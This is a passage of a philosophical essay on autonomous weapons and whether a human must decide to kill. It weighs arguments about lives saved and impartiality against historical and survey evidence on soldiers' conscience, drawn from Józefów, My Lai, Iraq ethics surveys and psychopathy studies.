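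He adds that enemies and civilians could benefit too, both from the risky captures that Zając described and from machines like one John Canning has proposed, which would target weapons instead of the people holding them. Riesen concedes that remotely operated robots share this advantage, and he presents his reasons as strong but not conclusive. Others go further. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* calls protecting American troops with these weapons a "moral imperative". Deptula, a retired American general, warns in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions would probably put more lives at risk.

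### Impartial rules

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argues in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) that the rule of law calls for autonomous weapons. He starts from the idea that law exists so that everyone can live under the same principles, applied impartially. People apply them badly because they tire, lose their nerve and favour their own side. Engineers could build machines without these faults, and could write the rules without time pressure while others checked their work. He imagines a country that wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its fighters will take revenge for old religious conflicts. If the country instead sent autonomous weapons that it had programmed itself, that side might win without taking revenge.

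Asaro would reply that law needs interpretation. MacIntosh accepts that on one view law is a continuing argument about what the rules mean, but he thinks a machine could still take part. Judges can often defend several readings of a case. A machine could pick one at random, find precedents to support it and write a judgment that lawyers would accept, because "good enough is all that law ever is". This sounds more like a criticism of judges than a defence of machines. A defendant who learned that a random choice had settled his case would have a grievance, even if the judgment was well written.

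Impartiality also has limits as an ideal. The Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's automatic death sentence partly because it treated all offenders alike. A country that programs weapons for another country's civil war has its own interests, and every machine it sends will consistently serve them. MacIntosh himself says that understanding the law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand it. He thinks engineers may one day build machines that can decide whether to obey, but armies are unlikely to want them.

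### The premise they share

These four arguments fit together if a person's moral status bears on whom others may kill, why, and how much danger they may impose on bystanders, but not on what kind of thing decides. The decider then matters only through its effect on the result. MacIntosh comes closest to saying this. He considers a machine general whose human soldiers kill on its orders, and thinks it matters less whether people control the killing than whether morality does. Simpson and Müller, like Riesen, are more cautious and leave room for other objections.

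Soldier (b) poses no difficulty for the premise, because his indifference wrongs nobody if he kills only people who are liable. This is an advantage, but a disadvantage is that, on the same condition, the racist soldier who fights within the rules and enjoys every death also wrongs nobody by his attitude.

Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, tries to support something like this premise with an imaginary war in which two nations agree to settle a dispute by sending only autonomous weapons into an empty zone, so nobody dies. Madock argues that anyone who objects to these weapons for lacking respect, reasons or responsibility must condemn even this war, which would be absurd. But the objections from respect and reasons are mainly about killing people, which does not happen in this war, and the human-decision requirement does not forbid machines from destroying each other.

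A lynching is a better test of the premise. Suppose a court would have sentenced a murderer to death, but a mob drags him from his cell and hangs him first. Even people who think he deserved to die can object that the decision was not the mob's to make. Opponents of the requirement can answer that the mob had no authorisation, whereas the officer in case (c) did. That explains the example, but opponents who give this answer accept that some reasons concern who decides. So they, like supporters, need an argument about whether it matters that the decider is a machine.

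### A thousand attacks

Suppose, using invented figures, that an army will make 1,000 attacks, each of which kills the one fighter it targets. Human crews would also kill 50 civilians by mistake, and autonomous weapons would kill 30.

Under an absolute requirement, the army must send the crews, even though 20 more civilians would die. This holds whether the machines would kill 49 civilians or only 5. Heyns accepted this in 2013, when he wrote that if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide, "no other consideration can justify" using them.

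If no human decision is required, the army should send the machines at 30 and at 5, and also at 49 if the difference is real. Simpson and Müller would add that a manufacturer who could feasibly have reached 30 must not stop at 49. Riesen's argument supports sending the machines even at 50, to protect the crews.

If saving lives can outweigh the requirement for a human decision, whether the army may use the machines depends on how bad it is to kill someone without one. Let *w* be this badness as a fraction of the badness of one civilian's wrongful death. The machines kill 1,000 fighters without a human decision, so the total wrong equals 1,000 × *w* wrongful civilian deaths, and the army may use the machines only if they save more civilians than that.

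| Civilians the machines kill | Civilians saved | Absolute requirement | Requirement that lives can outweigh | No requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | Crews | Machines if *w* is below 0.001 | Machines |
| 30 | 20 | Crews | Machines if *w* is below 0.02 | Machines |
| 5 | 45 | Crews | Machines if *w* is below 0.045 | Machines |

These thresholds are very low. If someone thinks that killing a fighter without a human decision is a tenth as bad as a civilian's wrongful death, the killings in this example are together as bad as 100 wrongful civilian deaths. Even a perfect machine could save only 50 civilians, so that person's requirement is absolute in practice.

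Defenders of the middle position could deny that the wrongs add up. Perhaps a thousand fighters' small complaints about how they died cannot together outweigh one civilian's life, just as a thousand headaches cannot. But then saving a single civilian is enough to justify using the machines, and the army should use them even at 49. The middle position therefore tends to turn into one of its rivals, unless its defenders can explain how small wrongs add up, but not to very much. It is easier to maintain in wars where each attack kills many civilians.

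The example also assumes that the number of attacks stays the same. If machines made attacking so easy that the army attacked 1,700 times, they would kill 51 civilians at the rate of 30 per 1,000 attacks. Simpson and Müller acknowledge the related danger that such weapons may make going to war too likely.

### A dignified life

Heyns expected the question of lives saved to "haunt the debate". He answers that the rights to life and dignity together protect a dignified life, not just survival, an idea he says the African human rights system emphasises. On this view, a society can reasonably accept some extra deaths to avoid living under machines that decide who dies, much as people might accept some extra crime to avoid constant surveillance.

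The obvious reply is that the 20 extra dead also had dignity and have lost any chance of a dignified life. Heyns's answer will be easier to accept for people who expect to survive than for people who live where the attacks will happen.

His comparison with the ban on torture helps less than it seems to. When police refuse to torture a suspect who has planted a bomb, the bomber kills the victims. In the example, the army kills the civilians whether it sends crews or machines, so it cannot say that it avoided doing wrong itself and that someone else caused the deaths.

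Heyns's best response is that the army could attack less often. It does not have to make exactly 1,000 attacks, and it can call some off if crews would kill too many civilians. This response works well when the attacks are optional, but less well when the army is trying to stop an invader who is killing civilians, because calling off attacks may then lead to deaths too.

### Measuring who makes fewer mistakes

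Much of this dispute depends on figures that writers have had to make up. Danaher invented the error rates for his soldier and his machine. In an interview with the Global Campus of Human Rights, a speaker supposes that people err 40 per cent of the time and machines 10 per cent, and asks who would answer for the machines' errors. Simpson and Müller call it "a deep and difficult question" whether machines will prove safer for civilians, and note that Arkin and another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, made opposite predictions. Arkin had tested his prototype only in simulation, and he listed some basic problems as unsolved, including how to recognise people who are out of the fight.

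The human side of the comparison is also uncertain. The army survey Arkin relies on covered soldiers' attitudes and the mistreatment of civilians, so it does not measure how often crews attack the wrong person.

A fair comparison would need many similar attacks by crews and machines, and someone independent to establish who died. If crews kill 50 civilians per 1,000 attacks on average, chance alone will often move the count by about seven in either direction, so a count of 49 for the machines would not show that they kill fewer. A count of 30 would be better evidence if each death were independent of the others, but civilian deaths come in clusters, and a single bomb on a wedding could account for the whole difference.

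Outsiders would struggle to make this comparison, because armies and manufacturers control much of the necessary information. The Dakota Digital Academy essay, although it defends these weapons, calls it highly unlikely that states and manufacturers will let others examine their new sensors and software. It proposes that they instead demonstrate their weapons in realistic tests against published standards, as makers of aircraft control systems do. Such tests would help, but would not fully reproduce an enemy trying to fool the machine. Simpson and Müller expect fighters to learn quickly which camouflage works, and some to use human shields, so a machine's error rate in one war may poorly predict its error rate in the next.

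## How conscience behaves in people who kill

The two soldiers in the missile case are fixed types, one with a conscience and one without. It takes evidence to establish how many real soldiers resemble each type, and whether someone who resembles soldier (a) at home still does after months of fighting. That evidence comes from personality tests, army surveys and court records. Nobody can run an experiment in which people really kill, so most of the evidence depends on what people said about themselves, sometimes decades later.

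### How many people lack a conscience

The closest psychologists come to measuring conscience is measuring psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include shallow emotions, deceitfulness and a lack of remorse. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults are psychopaths. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 7.9 per cent, and rates in individual samples ranged from 0 to 21 per cent.

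Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the test. In the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which psychologists treat as the standard, an assessor interviews a person, consults records and scores 20 items. Studies that used the checklist or a shorter version of it gave a pooled figure of 1.2 per cent, while studies that used other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires, gave 5.4 per cent. But psychologists developed the checklist in prisons, and some of its items count offences, such as juvenile delinquency and revoked parole. A cold man who has never broken a rule scores nothing on those items, so the checklist could easily miss soldier (b).

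The gap between 1.2 and 5.4 per cent may also reflect who took each test. The pooled rate was 12.9 per cent among staff of certain companies and professional bodies, 8.1 per cent among university students and 1.9 per cent in community samples. When Sanz-García and colleagues considered the test and the type of sample together, the effect of the test fell just short of statistical significance. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by applying six definitions of psychopathy to the same 682 people, and found low rates under all of them.

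None of these figures is a count of people without a conscience, because the tests also measure traits other than lack of remorse. Many researchers now think psychopathy is a matter of degree, in which case the count depends on the cutoff they choose. The 15 studies did not sample soldiers. The rate among soldiers could be higher because armies recruit mostly men, whose pooled rate was 7.9 per cent against 2.9 per cent for women, or lower because armies turn away some applicants with criminal records or obvious disorders. In a battalion of 500, a rate of 1.2 per cent would mean six psychopaths, and 7.9 per cent would mean about 40.

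Psychopathy is much more common among people who have killed unlawfully. In a separate meta-analysis, which Sanz-García and colleagues cite, 27.8 per cent of homicide offenders met the checklist's usual threshold. The rest scored below it, so most people who commit murder or manslaughter apparently do so despite having some capacity for remorse.

### American troops in Iraq

In August and September 2006 a United States Army team surveyed troops in Iraq about their mental health, and for the first time added questions about battlefield ethics. According to a report in Dawn, 1,767 troops took part, 1,320 of them soldiers and the rest Marines. Arkin used this survey to argue that machines might behave better than people.

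Wood (2007), in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, reported for the military's press service that only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines surveyed agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. The campaign group Human Rights First published figures showing that 17 per cent of each group agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. About four in ten would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life.

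Fewer troops admitted to abuse than held these attitudes. The Pentagon announced that about 10 per cent had mistreated non-combatants or damaged property unnecessarily, but that figure may be too low. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that 13 per cent of soldiers admitted to unnecessary property damage alone, and 6 per cent, perhaps including some of the same soldiers, to hitting or kicking a non-combatant without need. The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited good leadership. Her own survey contradicts her claim that they had not acted, although it covered fairly minor abuse and gives no figure for unlawful killings.

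The questions about reporting are harder to interpret. Only 36 per cent of soldiers said they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44 per cent for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. A soldier may think a friend did something terrible and still refuse to inform on him. He may also have had an accident in mind, since the question about injuring or killing was not limited to deliberate acts. So these answers measure loyalty and fear of investigators as well as conscience.

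The question about dignity and respect does not have this problem, because a soldier risked nothing by agreeing with it. It is hard to believe that more than half of these young people arrived in Iraq thinking that some civilians deserve no respect. But nobody asked them before they left home, so the survey cannot show how many the war changed. A second survey in 2007, of 2,195 soldiers, gave almost the same results.

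### One day in Józefów

The historian Christopher Browning studied Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit whose men had an explicit chance not to kill. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly from Hamburg, who had been dockers, lorry drivers, salesmen and clerks. Their average age was 39, so they had grown up before the Nazis took power. About a quarter belonged to the party.

On 13 July 1942, Major Wilhelm Trapp assembled the men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 outside the Polish village of Józefów. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) describes him fighting back tears as he explained their orders. They were to round up the village's 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. Trapp then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out. One man did, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp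 told the captain to be quiet, and ten or twelve others then stepped out, bringing the total to roughly one man in forty.

The evening before the shooting, a lieutenant asked for a different assignment because he could not take part in shooting unarmed women and children. More men avoided the shooting as the day went on. The captain of the first company refused several men who asked to be excused, but the company's first sergeant gave guard duty to others who asked him. A few loitered around the trucks looking busy. Some shot one or two people and could not go on, and officers excused those who were plainly failing or deliberately missing. But when a sergeant in another company repeated Trapp's offer, none of his men accepted it. In *Ordinary Men* (extract published in 2024), Browning estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become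 killers.

If at least 80 per cent of the battalion's 500 men killed, that is at least 400 men, or at least ten times the number of psychopaths that even the higher estimate for men would predict. Many of the killers showed signs of distress. They drank heavily that night and hardly ate, and one woke from a nightmare firing his gun into the barracks ceiling. During the round-up, men who were willing to shoot the sick and the frail mostly avoided shooting infants, although their orders included infants, and no officer intervened. Trapp spent the day away from the forest, weeping and complaining that orders were orders.

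Some of this distress may have been physical horror. The men were shooting people at point-blank range, and those who asked to stop often said that they were weak or that their nerves had gone, not that the killing was wrong. But a man who thought it was wrong might have found it safer to plead weakness, so it is hard to tell physical horror from moral objection.

Most of the men told investigators in the 1960s that they had had no choice. Some claimed not to have heard Trapp's offer. One admitted that he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward, and another admitted to cowardice. A third had only begun to consider years later whether what he did had been right. Those who refused gave reasons that had as much to do with their circumstances as with their principles. One was a craftsman who had his own business and did not care about promotion in the police. The lieutenant who had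 asked for other duties also owned a business, and he added that he had known many Jews through it.

Refusing had milder consequences than the killers later implied. One man who did not shoot got extra guard duty and no promotion, and officers regarded him as "no man". The lieutenant returned to Hamburg in November 1942 and rose in rank. But the men in front of Trapp could not have known this, and they had just watched a captain turn on the first man who moved.

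Browning worked from the interrogations of 210 former members of the battalion. The record is unusually rich, but many of the men had reason to lie because the truth could help convict them. The investigators also asked almost nothing about antisemitism, and the policemen did not bring it up. The testimony therefore cannot show how many men acted against their conscience and how many had a conscience that, like Huckleberry Finn's, had absorbed the morals around it and so objected less. Browning also knew of no other commander who so openly invited his men not to take part in a massacre.

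The men who stayed after Józefów found later killings easier, and they soon divided the work with auxiliaries whom the Germans had recruited from prisoner-of-war camps. The auxiliaries drove people out of their homes and onto the trains to Treblinka while the policemen surrounded the ghetto. Thirty years later the policemen still spoke of Józefów with horror. They spoke with detachment about the deportations, which killed far more people, and said that they had only stood in the cordon.

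### How people quiet their own objections

The psychologist Albert Bandura thought that people normally keep to their moral standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't, and that they can switch off this self-condemnation for particular acts. He called this moral disengagement. According to *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996), people can do this by tying a harmful act to a worthy purpose, passing responsibility to a superior or spreading it across a group, ignoring or playing down the harm, or vilifying the victim.

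Trapp's short speech used most of them. He told his men that the orders came from above and that bombs were falling on women and children in Germany. Witnesses also remembered him claiming that the Jews of the village had helped partisans, or that Jews had started a boycott of Germany. He seems to have been trying to make the task bearable for his men, and probably for himself.

In 2005 Bandura and two other psychologists published a study of staff at three American penitentiaries that carry out executions. They compared execution teams with support staff, who comforted the families and the condemned prisoner, and with guards who had no part in executions. The executioners scored highest on moral and economic justifications for the death penalty, on disowning personal responsibility and on dehumanising the prisoner. The support staff rejected such ideas even more firmly than the uninvolved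 guards did.

This comparison is interesting because the executioners and the support staff worked on the same deaths but had different jobs. But a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the job changed people's views or whether people chose jobs that suited their views. A deeper problem is that Bandura's measure does not distinguish sincere moral judgment from rationalisation. An executioner who has thought hard about the death penalty and sincerely concluded that it is just will score as high on moral justification as one who makes up reasons so that he can live with his work. So would soldier (a), who asked herself whether the killing was right and decided that it was. High scores for dehumanising the prisoner are better evidence of a silenced conscience, since a person can believe a sentence is just without thinking the prisoner less than human.

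People pass responsibility forward as well as back. Some jurors who vote for death believe that appeal judges will make the real decision, and that the prisoner will probably never be executed. One retiring warden said there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to see who would pull the switch.

### The soldiers who supposedly would not fire

The best-known evidence that conscience restrains soldiers is probably worthless. S. L. A. Marshall, an American journalist who served as an army historian in the Second World War, claimed in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that fewer than a quarter of American infantrymen in battle fired their weapons. He attributed this partly to fear and partly to an ordinary man's resistance to killing. The army changed its training in response, and writers still cite the claim as proof that most people cannot easily kill.

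Marshall said he got the figure from group interviews with soldiers soon after combat. He claimed to have filled about 800 notebooks, but when he died in 1977 his papers contained only a few of them and no statistical analysis. For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, a former lieutenant who had escorted Marshall to several such interviews in Korea in 1953. Marshall would sit in a bunker with about half a dozen men for an hour or two, asking what they had seen and done and jotting down an occasional note. He was trying to reconstruct the battle. The question of who had fired came up incidentally, and he did not ask every man. A captain who accompanied him in Europe could not remember him ever asking it.

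Brennan was recalling two or three occasions from a later war, half a century afterward, so his account alone cannot refute a figure from 1947. But it was up to Marshall to support his claim, and without notes or counts, nothing does. Chambers concludes that the figure was probably a guess, chosen because Marshall wanted a dramatic number. *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* tests the claim against the experience of Canadian troops and concludes that applying it to other armies is premature.

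Even a reliable figure would not have shown much about conscience, because counting shots does not distinguish men who decided to spare someone from men who did not fire for other reasons. A rifleman may fail to fire because he cannot see anyone, because shooting would give away his position, because he is terrified or because his weapon has jammed, as Brennan's did the first time he tried to use it.

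### Refusing and intervening

The evidence of restraint is firmer in cases where someone acted openly. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot supporting them from the air, saw troops advancing on a group of civilians in a shelter. He landed between them and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. Then he got other helicopters to fly the villagers to safety. His report to his superiors helped end the killing.

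Thompson received death threats for what he did, and a powerful congressman suggested that he was the one who deserved punishment. The army did not give him its medal for heroism outside combat with an enemy until 1998. Like Stigler, he had taken a serious risk for strangers on the other side, but he also had to threaten soldiers on his own side.

Soldiers in the same company behaved very differently. Robert Maples testified that he refused Lieutenant William Calley's order to turn his machine gun on people in a ditch. Paul Meadlo obeyed Calley, and another soldier remembered him crying as he fired. Meadlo's tears suggest that his conscience troubled him while he was killing, but it did not make him stop.

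Thompson's conduct owed something to his circumstances as well as his character. He came from outside the unit, he did not answer to Calley, and from the air he could see bodies where there had been no battle. The infantrymen had lost friends to mines and traps in the preceding weeks, and their officers had led them to expect enemy fighters in the village. Thompson might have behaved just as well in their place, but nobody can know that.

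Intervention on a smaller scale may be more common than these famous cases suggest. In an anonymous survey of 397 soldiers from one American brigade in Iraq in 2007, 34 said they had seen a member of their unit brutalise or mistreat a non-combatant, and 20 said they had stopped a comrade from mistreating one. Warner and colleagues do not report how many soldiers were in both groups, and people tend to remember their own conduct as better than it was. Still, stepping in does not seem to have been extraordinarily rare, at least when the abuse fell well short of a massacre.

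### What people carry afterwards

Research on moral injury is another way to look for conscience. In 2010 the psychologist Shira Maguen and colleagues reported on 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed someone or been responsible for a killing. These soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress and more problems with alcohol and anger than the others, even after the researchers accounted for exposure to other combat.

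This is good evidence that killing distresses many people in a way that danger alone does not explain. It is weaker evidence about moral judgement, because the survey recorded the soldiers' symptoms and not what they thought of what they had done. A soldier can have nightmares about a killing he considers justified, or sleep well after doing something he knows is wrong.

Drone crews kill without being in physical danger. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators in the United States Air Force and reported in 2014 that 4.3 per cent had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. That rate is lower than most estimates for troops returning from the battlefield, but fear for their own lives cannot explain the crews' symptoms, so distance does not remove the psychological burden altogether. The crews often watch a person for days before a strike and see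 the results on screen afterwards, so they may know more about the people they kill than an artilleryman does. Long shifts and lost sleep could also contribute to their symptoms, and a survey of this kind cannot separate those causes from guilt.

Suffering after a killing doesn't reliably change what a person does next. The policemen who felt sick in the forest at Józefów went on to search the countryside for Jews in hiding and shoot those they found. Heavy drinking helped some of them carry on. One member of the battalion, who did not drink, said the others drank because such a life was intolerable sober.

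### People and situations

The brigade in Iraq provides the clearest figures on how much a change of situation can do. After the surveys of 2006 and 2007, an American general ordered ethics training for all his troops. It lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Officers and sergeants showed their own men short clips from war films such as *Platoon* and discussed what soldiers should do. Warner and colleagues compared 397 soldiers surveyed a few months before the training with 421 from the same brigade surveyed about three months after it.

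| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Had damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |

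The last difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the others are not, and they are surprisingly large for about an hour of discussion. Some of the change may be in what soldiers were willing to write down, because their commanders had just told them which answers were correct. The researchers could not assign soldiers to training at random, and they could not follow individuals because the surveys were anonymous. But time in Iraq probably does not explain the improvement, since across the whole 2007 survey soldiers who had been there longer reported more misconduct.

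Combat had the opposite effect. Among the soldiers surveyed after training, 28 admitted to damaging property or hitting someone unnecessarily, and all 28 had been exposed to combat. Warner and colleagues scored exposure from 0 to 45, and each extra point was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds of mistreating a non-combatant, after adjustment for age, rank, mental health and other factors. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside their base averaged about 11 points more than the rest, a difference that would roughly double the odds. Post-traumatic stress made no difference once the researchers had adjusted for combat. Depression might have, but 28 cases were too few to tell.

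But situations do not fully explain how people behave. Most soldiers who had seen heavy combat did not report mistreating anyone. At Józefów, men with similar backgrounds were all offered the chance to step out, and only a few took it. At My Lai, Maples and Meadlo answered to the same lieutenant, but Meadlo shot villagers and Maples refused to.

A small minority of people probably lack a conscience. A much larger number have one, but orders, comrades, fear or habit can stop them from acting on it. The record supports both conclusions with some confidence, but it does not show how large either group is in any particular army, because nobody has tested soldiers before a war and then followed them into situations where they had to choose. Browning could identify refusers only after they had refused, and two of them said that having a business at home had made refusing easier.

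## Whether uneven conscience defeats the requirement

Soldier (b) is awkward for anyone who thinks a human must decide because killing calls for a conscience. He is human, so his decision satisfies the requirement, yet he has no more conscience than the machine. Heyns admitted that some humans lack the qualities he finds missing in machines, but replied, in only half a sentence, that machines "by their very nature" can never have them.

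### A dilemma about the decider

Supporters of the requirement have to say whether the person who decides must have a conscience, or whether it is enough that the person belongs to a species whose members usually have one.

- Suppose the individual's own conscience matters. Then soldier (b) should no more decide than the machine should, and if engineers ever built a machine with a conscience, it could decide as well as soldier (a). The rule would call for a conscientious decider and would have no need to mention humans.
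- Suppose being human is enough. Then soldier (b) may decide although he has no conscience, so conscience cannot be what makes his decision acceptable. Supporters would need some other reason to insist on a human.

In both cases, the argument needs another premise to get from "killing requires a conscience" to "killing requires a human". Heyns tries to supply it by claiming that machines, by their nature, cannot have a conscience. On this view, soldier (b) differs from a machine because the soldier lacks a conscience that people normally have.

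Even if that is true, it is hard to see why it should matter to the man in the field. When a job calls for an ability, people ask whether this applicant has it. Unlike a stone, a man blind from birth belongs to a species that can normally see, but nobody would let him drive a bus for that reason.

Species membership does seem to matter for moral status. Many people think that a newborn baby has full moral status because she is human, even though she cannot yet reason. But moral status concerns what others owe to her, and it does not qualify her to decide whom to kill.

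Heyns's own account of dignity adds to the difficulty. He holds that everyone is entitled to treatment according to "his or her own full merits", and he objects to weapons that respond to people generically, but admitting soldier (b) because he is human is also a generic judgement. Heyns could fairly answer that excluding machines as a category wrongs nobody, since a machine has no claim to individual treatment. But the man in the field does have such a claim, and it might require that whoever decides about him can understand what is at stake.

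A better defence is that "human" is a workable substitute for "conscientious". The law sets the voting age at eighteen, although some sixteen-year-olds are wiser than some adults, because officials can check a birth certificate but cannot measure wisdom. Similarly, an army can tell a soldier from a machine but cannot inspect a soldier's conscience before each attack. If most people have a conscience and no machine does, requiring a human is a sensible rule even though some people lack one.

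I think this is the most plausible defence of the requirement as a law. But it makes the rule a substitute, which is only as good as its results. If engineers built machines with the quality the rule was meant to secure, or armies found a better way to secure it, the rule would no longer serve a purpose. So this defence cannot support Heyns's claim that it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide.

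### The soldier in the comparison

How good a substitute "human" is depends on what people are like in combat. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. Heller draws on decades of psychological research to show how badly cognitive biases, physical limits, social prejudice and the pressures of danger distort real soldiers' decisions. He also thinks critics exaggerate how much soldiers reflect on the consequences of killing.

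Some critics do write as if a human decision were an infallible safeguard. Heller quotes Daniele Amoroso and colleagues, who claimed in 2018 that "only human decision-making guarantees the full appreciation of the value of individual life". Soldier (b) is enough to show that human decision-making does not guarantee this.

Most of Heller's evidence concerns competence, and a soldier with an excellent conscience can still mistake a farmer for a fighter. But Heller also argues that the law of war does not require compassion, that human soldiers bring stress and anger along with their compassion and these do more harm than the compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes has bad results.

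Schwarz and Renic replied that Heller treats the soldier as "not merely flawed, but irredeemably so". In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller answers that they offer no evidence that anyone can rid soldiers of their biases. Trainers can put soldiers through only so many situations, and they cannot make them realistically afraid of dying. A machine can train without sleep, and its training does not have to simulate fear because it feels none. The legal scholar Marta Bo objected that the comparison lacks a benchmark because statistics on human targeting errors are missing. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but thinks that laboratory studies and records of how accurately soldiers shoot partly address it.

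He may be too pessimistic about training. Reported misconduct fell after the army's ethics training in Iraq, which suggests that officers can affect how soldiers treat civilians. But this is weak evidence about split-second judgements under fire, where his case is strongest.

Heller is more cautious than his critics suggest. He would allow a machine only where it follows the law at least as well as soldiers would, and he puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use it. He expects machines to pass this test first in the air and at sea, and perhaps never in crowded cities. He says he will happily join the campaign against them if they never pass it.

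His criticism defeats any argument that relies on soldiers being reliably conscientious, but it does less damage to the claim that some soldiers sometimes hold back for reasons no machine would have. He also asks whether the difference between human error and machine error matters "to a dead civilian". That is a good question about the villagers, but it doesn't apply to the man in the field, who is a fighter and was not killed by mistake.

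### Excluding soldiers without a conscience

One way out of the dilemma is to accept that soldier (b) should not decide either. Purves and colleagues come close to this position in their discussion of a sociopathic soldier, as do Skerker and colleagues in their account of a contract between enemies. The position is consistent, and it explains why cases (b) and (c) both seem worse than case (a). It also replaces the human-decision requirement with a stricter rule that many human decisions would fail.

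How many soldiers would fail depends on whom the rule excludes. If it excludes only people who lack the capacity for conscience, surveys of psychopathy suggest that a few in every hundred would fail. If it also excludes people who have a conscience and ignore it, the number could be very large, as it probably was in Browning's battalion. An army that dismissed everyone whose conscience might give way under orders would have few soldiers left, and it could not identify in advance whom to dismiss.

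Supporters can therefore say, as Skerker and colleagues do, that soldiers need only have the capacity, whether or not they exercise it. This answers much of the objection, because most of the unevenness lies in how people use their consciences. On this view nearly all soldiers qualify, and recruiting soldier (b) was a rare mistake.

An unused capacity for conscience does nothing for the man in the field, so the best explanation of its value is that the soldier might use it another time. A soldier who ignored his conscience on Monday may listen to it on Tuesday, whereas soldier (b) has no conscience to listen to. If that is why the capacity matters, its value depends on how often soldiers use it and what happens when they do.

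### What screening can catch

Armies can turn away dangerous recruits, train the others and punish those who commit crimes. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* describes an American unit that failed to act on what it knew about one soldier, Steven Green. His convictions for drugs and underage drinking should have kept him out of the army, but the army needed volunteers for two wars and excused his record with what it called a moral waiver. In Iraq he told his comrades, a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. On a form, he listed killing Iraqis as his only interest.

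Green's leaders kept him on duty. He and three other soldiers slipped away from their post and raped and murdered a fourteen-year-old girl, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. Months later, army doctors diagnosed him with an antisocial personality disorder that predated his enlistment, and the army discharged him without knowing what he had done. A court later sentenced him to life in prison.

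A unit that had acted on these warnings could have prevented the murders, so the case doesn't count against screening. But Green openly revealed that he was dangerous. Soldier (b) keeps the rules and says nothing alarming, so an interviewer would have little reason to reject him. Training would teach him rules he already knows. The threat of prison might deter him, but only by appealing to his self-interest.

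So these measures can make soldier (b) safer without giving him a conscience, and a careful army would take similar measures with a machine. Schieman compares Green's moral blindness with that of a capable weapon and argues that commanders should restrict both. His example is Captor, an American naval mine from the late 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. It could mistake one vessel for another, so commanders had to control the risk by choosing where and when to lay it. If screening and supervision are enough to make soldier (b) acceptable, supporters of the requirement need to explain why testing and supervision could never be enough for the machine.

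Heyns would hold machines to a stricter standard than human soldiers. He points out that fellow soldiers usually judge a soldier accused of a crime and tend to sympathise with him, so extending the same leniency to machines would be a mistake. He also notes that the law expects more skill of a specialist than of a family doctor. These are good reasons for a higher standard, but a machine could in principle meet it.

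### Other people in the chain

When the person who fires lacks a conscience, someone else in the chain of command can sometimes make up for it. Justin Watt, a twenty-two-year-old private in Green's unit, pieced the crime together from second-hand accounts and reported it while serving in remote places alongside the armed men he was accusing. According to Schieman, gaps in the first report annoyed the battalion commander so much that he talked of charging Watt with making a false statement. Watt brought the murderers to justice, but he learned of the crime too late to save the family. Someone else's conscience can prevent a killing only if that person knows about it in time and has the power to stop it.

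Knowledge and power often belong to different people. Schieman gives the example of the fire-bombing of Japanese cities in 1945. The crews who dropped the bombs were poorly placed to judge whether the destruction was proportionate to its purpose. Robert McNamara, who helped plan the raids, was better placed, but his statement that he and his commander had been "behaving as war criminals" came almost sixty years later, in a documentary released in 2003.

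Invented figures can show how much the arrangement matters. Suppose an officer gives a wrongful order to attack. Nine in ten soldiers have a conscience, and those who do refuse such an order three times in ten. A randomly chosen soldier therefore refuses with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Each soldier decides independently, except in the last row of the table.

| Who carries out the order | Chance that someone stops the attack |
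|---|---|
| A machine that obeys every order | 0% |
| One soldier | 27% |
| Three soldiers, any of whom can stop it | 61% |
| Three soldiers, if the officer needs only one who is willing | 2% |
| Three soldiers who all follow the first one's lead | 27% |

When any of the three can stop the attack, it goes ahead only if all of them comply, and the chance of that is 0.73³, or about 39 per cent. When the officer needs only one willing soldier, the attack is stopped only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is 0.27³, or about 2 per cent. The massacre at Józefów was much closer to the second arrangement, because men who refused could step aside while others did the shooting.

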